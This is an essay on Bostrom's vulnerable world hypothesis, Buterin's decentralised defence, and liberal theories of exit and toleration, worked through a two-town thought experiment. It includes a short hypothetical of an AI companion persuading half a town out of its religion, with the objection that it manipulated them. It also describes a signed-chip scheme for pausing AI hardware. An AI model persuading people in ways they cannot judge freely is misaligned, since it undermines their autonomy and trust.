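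Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, so Bostrom suggests giving roughly equal probability to each tenfold range of destructiveness. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be attackers, and that devastating civilisation could take anywhere from 1 to 8,000 successful ones, with the probability spread in this way. Halving the number of would-be attackers removes only about 8% of the risk, which fits Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10%. A defence that blocks 99% of attacks cuts the possible successes from 8,000 to 80 and removes about half of the risk. Strong but imperfect defences therefore have considerable value under the same reasoning that makes Bostrom pessimistic about changing people's motives.

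The estimate of one person in a million is a guess. Bostrom points out that Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, which shows that such people exist but not how many there are. If only one capable person in a hundred million tried each year, blocking 99% of attempts would reduce the risk in the first example to 1% without further surveillance. The case for watching everyone depends as much on how many people would try as on how well the defences work.

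### What watching everyone would involve

Bostrom describes a system that might be thorough enough, called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He gave the tag its Orwellian name deliberately, and he does not conclude that the system would be desirable overall.

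False alarms would be a serious problem because real plotters are so rare. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If the world had 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly accused one in 1,000, there would be 8 million innocent prisoners.

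If one successful attack could kill billions, policing within each country would not be enough, because attackers could work wherever surveillance was weakest. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. An effective world authority could compel the refusing state to take part in surveillance. A world authority would also be needed for the second type in the table, since a government that monitors its own citizens perfectly may still attack another country.

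In principle, the two river towns could keep their own laws under such a regime. Bostrom argues only for the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes and for states to cooperate against the gravest dangers, neither of which requires agreement about worship or marriage. But people in both towns would have to wear the tags, even if one town considered constant observation a violation of its faith. Whoever controlled the system could later use it against unpopular beliefs. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and also warns that a captured world government might never let anyone try an alternative.

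Nick Bostrom doubts that the world could safely put off preparing until someone discovers a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while the warning might last only hours or days. States could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". It might be safer if the system could run only with the consent of several independent bodies and showed officials only the information they needed. It is unclear whether anyone could make this work in practice.

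Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, argues that fast and broad technological progress can make a black ball less likely, and that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk. After weighing costs and benefits, Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, also concludes that worldwide surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. These arguments weaken the case for building global surveillance now, but they cannot rule out a future weapon that other measures fail to stop.

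### When the centre is the danger

In *d/acc*, Buterin cites the freedom tag as an extreme case of central control in the name of safety. His main reply is that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, and his example is Covid-19. He writes that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge airborne spread, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates caused a lasting political backlash.

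The origin of the pandemic is still disputed, so the first of these examples is weak evidence. The second is stronger, because people who do not know that a disease travels through the air will not see the point of air filters. A central authority can spread one mistake everywhere, while separate communities may notice that a neighbour's approach works better. However, separate communities also run separate laboratories, and one careless laboratory can harm everybody.

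A rough calculation shows that the choice between defence and surveillance depends on how likely surveillance is to lead to permanent tyranny. In the earlier example of a million capable people, a defence that blocks 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of failing in a century. Suppose surveillance would cut this to 1%, but brings some chance each year of a permanent tyranny as bad as that failure. Surveillance is the safer choice only if that chance is below about 1% a year. At 0.1% a year, the century's risk of tyranny is 10%, and at 2% it is 87%. Nobody has a reliable estimate for a system that has never existed, and people who distrust their government will choose a higher figure than people who trust it.

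Buterin would instead let everyone have the means of protection. In his story of the 2042 pandemic, open-source instructions allow any modern medical facility in the world to make a vaccine within weeks. A country could then protect itself without waiting for a foreign company or a world health authority. Bostrom would prefer to restrict access to some of the same equipment. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine for it. Both proposals address real risks. Buterin's guards against a supplier who refuses to help, and Bostrom's guards against a customer who wants to make a virus.

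In *Balance of power*, a late 2025 essay, Buterin goes further and proposes forcing technology to spread. He worries that a new product can now reach millions of people while only its maker can change it. His precedents include the European Union's requirement of a common charger, China's demands that foreign companies share technology, and American efforts to ban contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. He also suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax if the maker shares the technology openly.

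Forced diffusion could prevent one company or government from dominating the rest, but it could also raise the number of people capable of an attack. If that number grew tenfold, defences would have to cut the share of attacks that get through to a tenth of its present level to keep the risk the same. Buterin relies on defensive technology to make wide diffusion safe, so it matters a great deal which technologies spread first. The policy also relies on central power to prevent a greater concentration of power elsewhere, because governments must be strong enough to make powerful companies give up their secrets.

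Other tools can spread with less danger. In 2026 Buterin urged Ethereum's developers to build "sanctuary technologies", free and open-source tools that help people communicate, save and work together despite outside pressure (Peaster, *Vitalik*, 2026). These tools might protect a community from an overbearing government, but they do not protect it from an engineered disease.

### If powerful AI arrives before the defences

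The strongest objection, in Buterin's view, came from AI safety critics, who argued that there might not be enough time to build defences. Fifty years might be long enough to install air filters everywhere and rewrite insecure software, but the critics thought that AI as capable as people might be three years away, and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, another three years after that. In that case, society would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin himself thinks superintelligence could take between five and fifty years.

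His first answer is liability, which means making people pay for the damage they cause. He would start with the users of AI, because they decide what it does. He would add the companies that develop the models or offer them as a service, since a user may be too poor to pay for a catastrophe. *d/acc* also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A power company would then have a financial reason to secure its computers without an official telling it how.

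Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 million can lose no more than that, even if it causes $10 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to be careful. No one could sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. Buterin also thinks the most likely culprits in an AI disaster are armed forces, which governments usually exempt from safety rules.

His fallback is to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. In the version he describes in most detail, manufacturers would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not stop one country's machines while keeping another's running. Inspectors would check a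 random sample of the hardware, and consumer computers would be exempt.

Because the mechanism needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could cause a pause by withholding its signature. This makes it easier to stop AI in an emergency but also easier to stop it by mistake. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, through a technical fault or a political quarrel, the world's AI hardware would shut down about once every eight months. If the chance were 0.1%, it would happen about once every six years. Requiring only two signatures would make accidental shutdowns rarer, but two bodies would then have to agree to start a pause.

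A cut in computing power would also lose its effect over time. If better methods reduced the computing power needed for the same results by two-thirds each year, developers would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. Buterin himself expects that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. A one-year pause can still be valuable if people use it well, since the first Covid-19 vaccines took slightly less than a year. But two years is very little time to rebuild the world's insecure software or fit its buildings with clean air.

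This scheme would itself need a good deal of central coordination. Chip makers would have to install the controls, rival governments would have to admit inspectors, and everyone would have to accept international bodies with the power to switch off a major industry. Countries that agree on little else might sign up, as Japan and the United States did with naval limits in 1922, but any large country that could make its own chips would defeat the scheme by staying out.

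The concession is still much narrower than Bostrom's surveillance. The bodies could stop machines, but the system would not give them recordings of anyone's private life or a say over how a community lives. Buterin also wants the limits to apply equally to everyone. He rejects the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then impose limits on China. Even with decentralised defence, Buterin's plan therefore still needs global agreement, at least if AI develops quickly. Rivals would have to agree on a specific danger and on who may declare an emergency, but they would not have to settle their wider disagreements about values.

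### Who pays for protection

Someone still has to buy a defence that could replace some surveillance, and Nielsen points out that safety is a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay. Suppose an air filter costs a restaurant $300 a year and brings it $100 in fewer sick days and happier customers. It might also save other people $1,000 by preventing infections from spreading beyond the restaurant. The filter is well worth buying for society as a whole, but the owner would lose $200 a year by installing it. A subsidy of just over $200 a year would make it worthwhile for the owner.

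Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines had earned ten times as much, because others would have more reason to prepare for the next pandemic. He criticises Buterin's 2023 essay for not explaining how to change the market so that safety is profitable. Appealing to developers' values may inspire some of them, but it does not settle who covers the restaurant's $200.

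Companies supply the kinds of safety that help sell their products. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that work on making AI systems controllable is safety of this kind, and that it speeds up the development of more powerful systems. Customers will pay for an AI that follows instructions, but protecting other people from what those customers do with it is much harder to sell.

In his reply to the AI safety critics, Buterin treats funding public goods as essential to d/acc. Open-source projects give away what they make, so many have trouble earning money. Quadratic funding, the scheme he tested with Gitcoin, can turn into a popularity contest in which visible applications beat the obscure software they depend on. Letting experts choose makes popularity matter less, but favours projects whose developers know the experts.

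His latest proposal, deep funding, asks jurors small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models estimate the answers to the remaining questions, and the models that best match the jurors' answers have the most influence on the result. This could improve how a fund divides its money, but somebody still has to provide the money. Governments have usually paid for large public goods through compulsory taxes. Donations are voluntary, but they let most beneficiaries contribute nothing, so a programme that avoids central control may struggle to pay for defence on the scale it needs.

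### Who controls the protection

Buterin rejects medieval castles as a model, but modern defences can create the same dependence on a protector. A city protected by missile interceptors relies on whoever supplies and fires them, while a household with its own air filter needs little more than electricity and replacement parts to keep it running.

Open-source software only partly solves the problem of concentrated control. Nielsen argues that technology concentrates control in the hands of the people who make it, even if everyone is free to inspect and change it. His browser is open source, but he uses the version he is given, because very few people have the skill and time to alter a browser. A free licence does give users an important protection, since other programmers can take over a project if its makers abuse their position, but most people still depend on a small group of experts for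 their safety.

The strongest AI tools for computer security are harder to share. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and offered it to selected organisations through its Glasswing programme, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would have access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

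The case for such limits is that few people want to carry out an attack, but the more people who are able to, the more likely it is that someone will. A model that can break into a simulated network for a few hundred dollars greatly increases the number of people able to try. Wider access would also help defenders less than one might expect, because volunteers already receive reports of flaws faster than they can check them. The argument is strongest for a short delay. If other developers release similar models within a few months, organisations that take five months to install a fix will not have installed it in time to benefit from the delay.

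Restricted access also gives a few companies knowledge that others would like to have. Anthropic has reported thousands of unpatched flaws to maintainers to get them fixed. Some are false alarms, but a thief or a government that obtained the details could use the rest to attack other people's computers, so Anthropic now has to guard them.

Organisations outside the programme have to wait for others to protect them. A large company with approved access can search its own private software for flaws. A small hospital abroad may depend on a program that no approved company uses, and its only option may be to persuade a foreign firm to examine it. AI developers could reduce this dependence by letting any maintainer run the strongest model on their own code only. The developers would still have to verify who maintained each program, and they could still refuse a maintainer access.

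## Disputes over what counts as an attack and who may stop abuse

Before anyone can build a defence, somebody has to decide what it should keep out. This is easy when a thief breaks into a hospital's computers. It is harder when a preacher takes pamphlets to a town across the river, because people in his own town consider this a kindness while people in the other consider it an attack on their children.

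Buterin distinguishes cyber defence from info defence by how readily people agree about who the attacker is. *My techno-optimism* places scams between the two. People can argue about whether an investment scheme is a fraud, though less than they argue about politics.

The difference affects who can run the defence. One person can fit a lock, but a tool that warns people about scams has to draw on many people's judgement of which schemes are fraudulent. Buterin also concedes that the word "defence" fits some of the tools he recommends only loosely, because they help people reach agreement instead of protecting them from an attacker. One of these, pol.is, identifies statements that otherwise opposed groups both accept.

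People can disagree about whether taking digital money is theft. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and moved out currency worth about $50 million. Most people called this theft, but others replied that the investors had agreed to be bound by the program, which allowed the withdrawal. Most of the network adopted a change that returned the money, while those who objected kept running the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic. Each side could keep the version it preferred because anyone can copy a blockchain, which is not true of land such as the valley the two towns share.

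### Testing the harm principle

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Both towns could adopt this rule without changing their religion, but they would still have to decide what counts as harm.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) distinguishes two versions of the rule. The strict version forbids little more than violence and theft. The loose version also covers indirect harms, such as a cigarette advertisement that leads more people to smoke. Alexander thinks hardly anyone wants to stop at the strict version. But the loose version revives the old disputes, because each town can claim that the other's way of life does indirect harm.

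Suppose a printer in the free town publishes cartoons mocking the strict town's prophet. Mill would not count the believers' distress as harm, because if it counted, a majority could forbid anything that disgusted it. The strict town can keep the cartoons out of its shops and off its screens. But some of its members believe that God will flood the whole valley if anyone in it insults him, so they think the printer is putting everyone there in physical danger. To apply Mill's rule, the towns would have to settle whether the flood is coming, and that is part of their religious disagreement.

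The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thinks it matters whether people have to see what offends them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that a small community whose members meet face to face may forbid conduct that a nation should allow, since people in a nation can mostly avoid it. He admits that he can't say whether a majority, if it may require clothes on public streets, may also require everyone there to wear a badge proving that they have given to the poor, because it finds people without badges offensive.

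An individual can avoid missionaries more easily, but the towns may disagree about who should block them. If every household in the strict town has its own filter, a woman who is curious about other religions can switch hers off. If the town council runs one filter for everybody, it protects her neighbours from preachers but also stops her from hearing them. In the federation Alexander imagines, a central government would stop any community from broadcasting unwanted media at another. Each community would decide how much contact it had with the outside, so the curious woman would have to accept her council's filter or leave.

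The towns are more likely to agree about pollution, because dirty water makes believers and unbelievers equally ill. They can still argue about how much is acceptable and who should pay. Suppose a tannery upstream saves 50,000 a year by dumping waste in the river, and the town downstream could make its water safe with a filter costing 20,000 a year. The filter is cheaper than ending the dumping, but the towns need a rule about who has to buy it. No community can filter its own share of the atmosphere, so greenhouse gases need a common limit, which Alexander's central government would enforce with its army.

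Filters can't protect someone from being shunned, because there is nothing to block. If a baker in the strict town gives up his faith, his brothers may refuse to eat with him and his customers may buy their bread elsewhere. Mill thought people were entitled to avoid someone they disapproved of and to warn others about him. Forcing the brothers to eat with the baker would violate their freedom. But in a small town, a boycott can ruin him as thoroughly as a fine. Alexander considers such social pressure at least as serious a breach of liberal principles as a bad law.

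Persuasion by AI raises many of the same problems as missionary work and adds doubt about whether the listener is choosing freely. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can already out-persuade experts. Suppose the free town offers everyone across the river a friendly AI companion that tells no lies and talks half of them out of their religion within a year. Those who left the faith might say they had learned something, while those who kept it might say a machine had manipulated their friends.

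Nielsen observes that people who spread misinformation often sincerely believe they are doing it for the listener's good, and that claims considered misinformation today can later become conventional wisdom. The towns would therefore struggle to find someone they both trusted to judge which content is misleading. They might agree more easily to forbid machines from posing as a person or a neighbour, because neither town wants strangers to fool it about who is speaking.

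A filter can settle a dispute privately if the harm depends on exposure and the person it protects controls it. This covers cartoons that nobody has to look at, preachers at the door, and many messages from an AI. The towns need common rules for dirty air and water, impersonation, streets that everyone has to use, and parents and councils who control what other people can see.

### Voting on what is harmful

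Buterin's experience with Gitcoin shows why groups may struggle to make such rules by voting. Under quadratic funding, with enough matching money, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project therefore receives $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. Buterin proposed letting people pay to vote against a project. In a simple version, the square roots of their payments count against it.

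Suppose 120 people from the free town and 80 from the strict town use this scheme to fund their schools, and each gives $1 to their own. The schools receive $14,400 and $6,400. If everyone also pays $1 against the other school, the free town's school gets (120 − 80)², or $1,600, and the strict town's gets nothing. People have paid twice as much, and the two schools together receive less than a tenth of what they did before.

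The negative votes would be useful if the strict town's school were training arsonists. But the formula counts only how many people object and how much they pay, so it treats people who are disgusted the same as people who are injured. Many online communities end up handing such decisions to officials. *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* (Grimmelmann, 2025) argues that every online community above a moderate size tends to develop a bureaucracy to moderate posts. This happens even though members can usually leave an online community far more easily than a town.

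### A right to leave

Even if the towns agreed on which things crossing the river counted as attacks, they would still disagree about how people were treated on the other side. A wall that keeps crusaders out of the strict town also keeps out anyone who comes to help a beaten wife or a sick child.

Mill considered a similar problem when some of his contemporaries wanted to force the Mormons of Utah to give up polygamy. He disliked the practice, but he thought its opponents should send missionaries instead of soldiers. He opposed force as long as the Mormons attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave, and the people who suffered under the practice had not asked outsiders for help.

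The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas's theory of a free society, set out in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), centers on the freedom to leave. He describes such a society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy. He starts from freedom of conscience, which for him includes the freedom to form groups that reject freedom. *The Inviolable Conscience*, a Mises Institute review of his work, applies this to religious groups that keep women at home. A state that ended the practice would violate the consciences of members who wanted to continue it. In Kukathas's view, a woman who objects keeps her liberty as long as she is free to leave.

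Kukathas illustrates this with Fatima, the wife of a Malay fisherman, who has never thought of living differently. He considers her free because nobody forces her to act against her conscience. He also distrusts, with reason, the states that would rescue people like her. For much of the twentieth century, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families and claimed it was for the children's good.

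Nozick's "framework for utopia" also rests on the right to leave. People may found communities with any rules they like, including bans on books and strict limits on sexual behaviour. A minimal state stops the communities from attacking one another and protects anyone who wants to leave. Nozick thinks that people who want the whole world to share their way of life can accept this framework if they are willing to rely on persuasion, and that only those who would use force have to reject it. The river towns could therefore accept it and keep trying to convert each other.

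Nozick was less comfortable about communities that change their rules. A person who has spent decades in a town and has friends and work there loses far more by leaving than a newcomer loses by not joining. He suggested that people joining a community could insist on a contract that compensates them if the rules change. This could help adults who choose to join, but people born in the community never had a chance to bargain.

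Alexander's federation gives more power to the centre. Anyone who wants to leave a community can get a free ticket out at an embassy of the central government. Every child has to attend a class about the other communities, and if a town tries to stop someone from reaching the embassy, the government destroys the town. A strict town might well regard the compulsory class as missionary work backed by an army. The government otherwise lets communities keep this kind of information out, but it has to send it in to guarantee that people can leave.

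### People for whom leaving is hard

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that a right to leave a group gives the least help to the members who need it most. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn to see obedience as a virtue. A woman may have the same legal right to leave as her brother but be far less able to use it. She may also want fair treatment without giving up the religion and family she loves.

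This matters even to people who stay. In a simple model, a community's leaders can make a member's life worse by any amount up to what the member would lose by leaving. Beyond that, the member leaves. A man with a trade and some savings might lose 10 units of well-being by leaving. His sister, who has no money and would lose her children, might lose 60, so the leaders can impose six times as much harm on her. If a refuge offered housing, training and help with custody, her loss might fall to 20. The leaders would then have to treat her better or she would leave. Alexander similarly expects employers to treat their workers better if the workers can easily move to another community.

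Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but argue that people need both the means to leave a group and freedom from coercion when leaving. In his later *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas notes that the role and scope of the right to leave depend partly on the group, the person's position in it, and the society the person wants to enter. He and his critics disagree mainly about whether anyone may interfere with a group to make leaving easier.

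The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished between losses from leaving a group that justify state interference and losses that don't. Some losses are part of what membership means, as when a person who leaves a church can no longer receive its sacraments. Others arise because former friends choose to stay away. Barry thought the state should not interfere in either case, but should act when a group imposes losses it has no right to impose.

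Property disputes show how hard it can be to draw that line. The Hutterites, a Christian group with colonies in Canada, hold all their property in common. When one colony expelled several members for joining another church, the expelled members asked for a share of its assets, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused. The colony was following the terms of common ownership that its members had agreed to. But someone who has worked on a farm for decades and would leave with nothing has a strong reason to keep quiet about a change of faith.

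Even easy exit might change less than its supporters hope. Alexander points out that Americans can easily move between fifty states with different laws, yet few do for political reasons. He concludes that his archipelago is more useful as an ideal to compare societies against than as a practical plan.

Children haven't chosen their community. Kukathas's critics press him hardest on this, because he has accepted that toleration may extend to communities that leave children illiterate or refuse them ordinary medical care. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, reviews Kukathas's book with some sympathy and grants that states have often intervened badly. But Norton fears that without effective exit or any regulation, the archipelago could become a "mosaic of tyrannies". He would let the state remove a child whose parents failed to meet minimal standards of care.

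Schooling divides liberals more than medicine does. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Weinstock, in *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, expects liberals who care most about autonomy to disagree with those who care most about toleration about such cases. Those who put autonomy first want children to be able to judge their parents' way of life, while those who put toleration first are more willing to let parents pass it on.

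Nozick wrote that somebody must ensure children learn about the alternatives to their own community, but he did not explain how. The Natural Rights Libertarian blog post *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* suggests letting people who received too little education sue their parents or community leaders once they grow up. This avoids a single curriculum for every community and lets a court judge each case. But by then they have already missed the education, and they may not know enough to find a lawyer.

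The blogger also expects trade to solve much of the problem. A community has to sell something to pay for medicine and other goods, so it needs to teach its children useful skills. Dealing with outsiders will then teach them about other ways of life. Some defensive technologies would weaken this pressure, including the tools Buterin recommends for living comfortably without long supply chains. A town that makes its own power, food and medicine is harder to starve into surrender, but it has less need to let its children meet outsiders.

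### A fortified town that keeps slaves

Slavery is a useful test because Kukathas's theory condemns it without appealing to equality, on the ground that slaves are not free to leave. Suppose a mining town of 10,000 people enslaves 500 of them. The owners earn 2,000 a year more from each slave than from a free worker, or 1 million a year in all. The town has spent 20 million on its defences, and an attacker would have to spend five times as much to overcome them. The table compares four responses, using invented figures.

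| Response | Cost to outsiders | Result if it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed rescue | 100 million, plus deaths | Frees the slaves who survive the attack | Someone with the right to judge and the force to break in |
| Sanctions | 800,000 a year in lost trade | Costs the owners 1.5 million a year, more than slavery earns them | Cooperation from all the main trading partners |
| Refuge | 10,000 for each person who escapes | Frees 50 people in the first year if one in ten escapes | A way past the guards, and a promise not to send anyone back |
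| Payment for reform | 1.1 million a year | Makes freeing the slaves more profitable than keeping them | Owners who will take money, and inspectors |

Armed rescue costs 200,000 per slave, not counting deaths. It would cost 40,000 if the town's defences cost only as much to overcome as to build, so better defence has made rescue five times as expensive. Rescuers also have to govern the town afterwards, or the owners may enslave people again.

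Ruling out invasion can leave outsiders unable to stop a government from killing its own people. The Khmer Rouge government killed well over a million people in Cambodia before Vietnam invaded and overthrew it in January 1979. Vietnam acted largely for its own security and then occupied the country for a decade. But if Cambodia's borders had been impossible to cross, the killing would probably have continued.

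Sanctions avoid an assault but depend on buyers acting together. If one large neighbour kept buying from the mine, the owners' loss might fall from 1.5 million a year to 300,000, and slavery would be profitable again. The neighbour could also demand a discount, which gives it a reason to ignore the sanctions. Meanwhile, the owners may pass any shortage on to the slaves.

Refuge requires the least from other communities, since one willing neighbour is enough. If a tenth of the slaves escaped each year and the owners could not replace them, about 174 of the 500 would remain after ten years. But sensors that detect invaders can also detect runaways. If the sensors cut escapes to one in a hundred a year, about 452 would remain. Refuge also depends on the neighbours' laws. Before the American Civil War, the Constitution required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, which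 led many to continue to Canada. Two towns could keep the peace between them by promising to return each other's runaways, but this would harm everyone who wanted to leave.

Britain set a precedent for paying owners when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. It allocated them £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and most of them had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Mine owners who were paid a lump sum could also take the money and enslave people again. Yearly payments that stop if inspectors find a slave would give them a continuing reason to comply. The offer should cover only people the owners held before it was made, so that nobody captures more people to be paid for releasing them.

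For a community this well defended, offering refuge to enslaved people and paying owners to free them look much better than an assault. But owners who consider slavery a religious duty may refuse the money and seal the border. Outsiders would then have only sanctions and war left, and the defences would make war take far more lives and money. Peaceful pluralism can therefore protect some of the worst communities along with the rest.

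The towns might not agree on who is a slave. Suppose 50 of the 500 signed contracts to serve for life. Mill held that people are not free to give up their freedom altogether. Cohen's *What the Liberal State Should Tolerate Within Its Borders* argues that a liberal state should tolerate even slavery if the person chose it autonomously. Most legal systems are closer to Mill. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) points to bankruptcy and divorce, which let people escape promises that turned out badly. Letting everyone leave at any time, whatever they signed, would free the 50 without anyone having to decide how autonomous their choice had been. It would also make every lifelong vow unenforceable, which some religious communities would object to.

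Buterin briefly suggests that people might one day upload their minds to computers and protect themselves from physical harm by making backups. This would separate safety from exit even further, because a backup could save someone from an explosion but would not by itself let them leave a computer that somebody else controlled.

### The least the towns must agree on

The river towns can disagree about God, marriage and what makes a good life, but they must agree on where the border runs and on rules for what may cross it, including water, smoke, goods, messages and people. Each town must let its members leave and must refuse to send back the other's runaways. Somebody also has to settle disputes about these rules.

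According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick similarly held in his later work that a society may compel people to follow only an "ethics of respect", which consists of rights against interference. But the towns could interpret those rights differently. The strict town may see a father's authority over his daughter as one of his rights, while its neighbours see it as interference with her rights.

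Choosing a judge brings back some of the danger of a common ruler. Kukathas puts no authority above the others, so nobody has a special duty to make a community let its members leave. Alexander's central government has that duty, but in a world that favours defence it would need a large force to carry it out. Suppose there are 20 communities, each with defences worth 1 million that cost 5 million to overcome. If each contributes 250,000, the central government can afford to break into one of them. If three others add their defences to those of the accused community, it needs 20 million.

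This limits what a corrupt centre could do, as long as the communities defend one another. It also means the centre could free people from a community that stood alone, but might be unable to if several communities kept slaves and defended one another. A reply to Kukathas in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016) accepts that no arrangement can fully protect people from both local despots and a distant bureaucracy.

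A panel could judge ordinary disputes without an army of its own. Each town would appoint one member, and those two would choose a third. The panel could measure the pollution in the river and decide who should pay for a filter. Deciding when a child is old enough to leave would be harder. The strict town might say 21 and its neighbours 14. They could compromise on 17 without agreeing about what parents owe their children, but a girl of 15 who wanted to leave would have to wait two years.

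## Whether peace can last on security without moral agreement

Suppose the river towns settle on 17 and also agree on a border and a panel of judges. Neither town thinks the terms are just, but each keeps to them because the other's walls are strong and it would lose more in a war than it could gain. Philosophers call this a modus vivendi, a settlement that parties keep because it suits their interests and relative power, not because they think it just. For peaceful pluralism to rest on defence alone, such a settlement has to last for generations while rulers, populations and beliefs change.

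### Armour in place of rules

Thomas Hobbes, writing just after the English Civil War, argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Since nobody is safe, everyone has a reason to make peace and accept a ruler who can keep order.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagines people without this vulnerability. They have shells like giant land crabs, which no attack can pierce, and can draw their food from the air. Rules against violence would then lose the special necessity they have for us, and so would the basic property rules that let a farmer keep a crop until someone eats it. Hart thinks that, as things are, there would be no point in a legal system having any other rules if it lacked these.

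This is the purest case of protection replacing agreement, because the crabs would not even have to agree that murder is wrong if nobody could commit it. But Hart also had to give them the second power, which matters as much as their shells. If the crabs had perfect shells but lived on fish, they could starve one another by emptying the sea, so they would need rules about fishing. The river towns share water and buy each other's goods, so they resemble the fish-eating crabs more than Hart's. A shell would also not help a young crab whose own parents mistreated it.

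In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart lists the facts that make some rules necessary for people who want to survive. People are vulnerable, their altruism is limited, and food and shelter are scarce. They are also nearly equal, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long. Defensive technology reduces vulnerability, but it can upset the equality. If the strict town gets its shell ten years before its neighbours, it has much less reason to compromise during those years, while its neighbours still have as much reason as before.

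Hart observed that a legal system can give a group of slave owners the minimum protections while denying their slaves any protection from violence. The case for defensive technology therefore depends on everyone having it, as Buterin also holds when he rejects the feudal castle.

One advantage of armour over rules is that good enough armour would protect its owner even from people who were ready to destroy others regardless of the harm to themselves. Hart calls such people devils, and points out that rules against violence would be impossible among them and unnecessary among angels.

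### When one side grows stronger

The American philosopher John Rawls doubted that a modus vivendi could last. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he compares it to a treaty between two hostile states. Sensible negotiators write the terms so that neither state gains by breaking them, but each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

His main example is the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was because neither could win, and toleration would have ended once either side became dominant. Rawls made the same argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

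Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same political principles for their own moral reasons. One person might support freedom of worship because she thinks God wants only willing believers. Another might support it because he thinks everyone should choose their own way of life. A third might have no general theory, but care more about fair cooperation than about whatever conflicts with it. Rawls's test is whether these people would still support the principle if their own group gained most of the power.

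The objection assumes that a group becomes able to dominate the others as it grows richer or more numerous. Defence can prevent this. Suppose the strict town values toleration at 60, ruling its neighbours at 100 and defeat at 0, and that war subtracts 20 whether it wins or loses. With a chance p of winning, it can expect 100p − 20 from attacking, so it attacks if p is above 0.8. As its population grows, p may rise above 0.8, leading the town to end the truce, as Rawls predicts.

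Suppose that better defences raise the losses from war to 50. Even certain victory would then bring the town a net 50, less than the 60 it gets from toleration, so it keeps the truce however large it grows. But if a religious revival doubles the value of ruling the neighbours to 200, the town attacks once p is above 0.55. A new weapon that reduced the losses from war could also give the town reason to attack once it grew strong enough. In a defence-favouring world, then, changes in population and wealth threaten a modus vivendi less than changes in weapons and zeal do.

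Rawls (2001), in *Justice as fairness*, cares about what keeps a society stable as well as how long it lasts. He wants citizens to support its institutions willingly because they have grown up under them and think them just. A truce between well-defended enemies could fail this standard and still last for centuries. The objection therefore raises a real concern about the quality of the peace, but it gives no reason to expect a war.

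### From truce to agreement

Rawls also described how a modus vivendi could grow into a moral agreement. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, because the alternative was endless civil war. He thought their descendants could come to support it for moral reasons, and that this would be easier because most people have never worked out exactly how their religion bears on their politics. A shopkeeper in the strict town might believe that heresy is a terrible sin and also that a judge should hear both sides, without asking whether the two beliefs are consistent.

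She can therefore come to value the settlement for the good it does. If she later notices that it conflicts with her religion, she may adjust the religion. Trust grows as people see others deliberately doing their part, and the longer this continues, the more it grows. Rawls adds that it is hard to keep believing people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time. People also learn from the settlement's success that such a society is possible, though for centuries it had seemed natural to think that a country needed a single faith to hold together.

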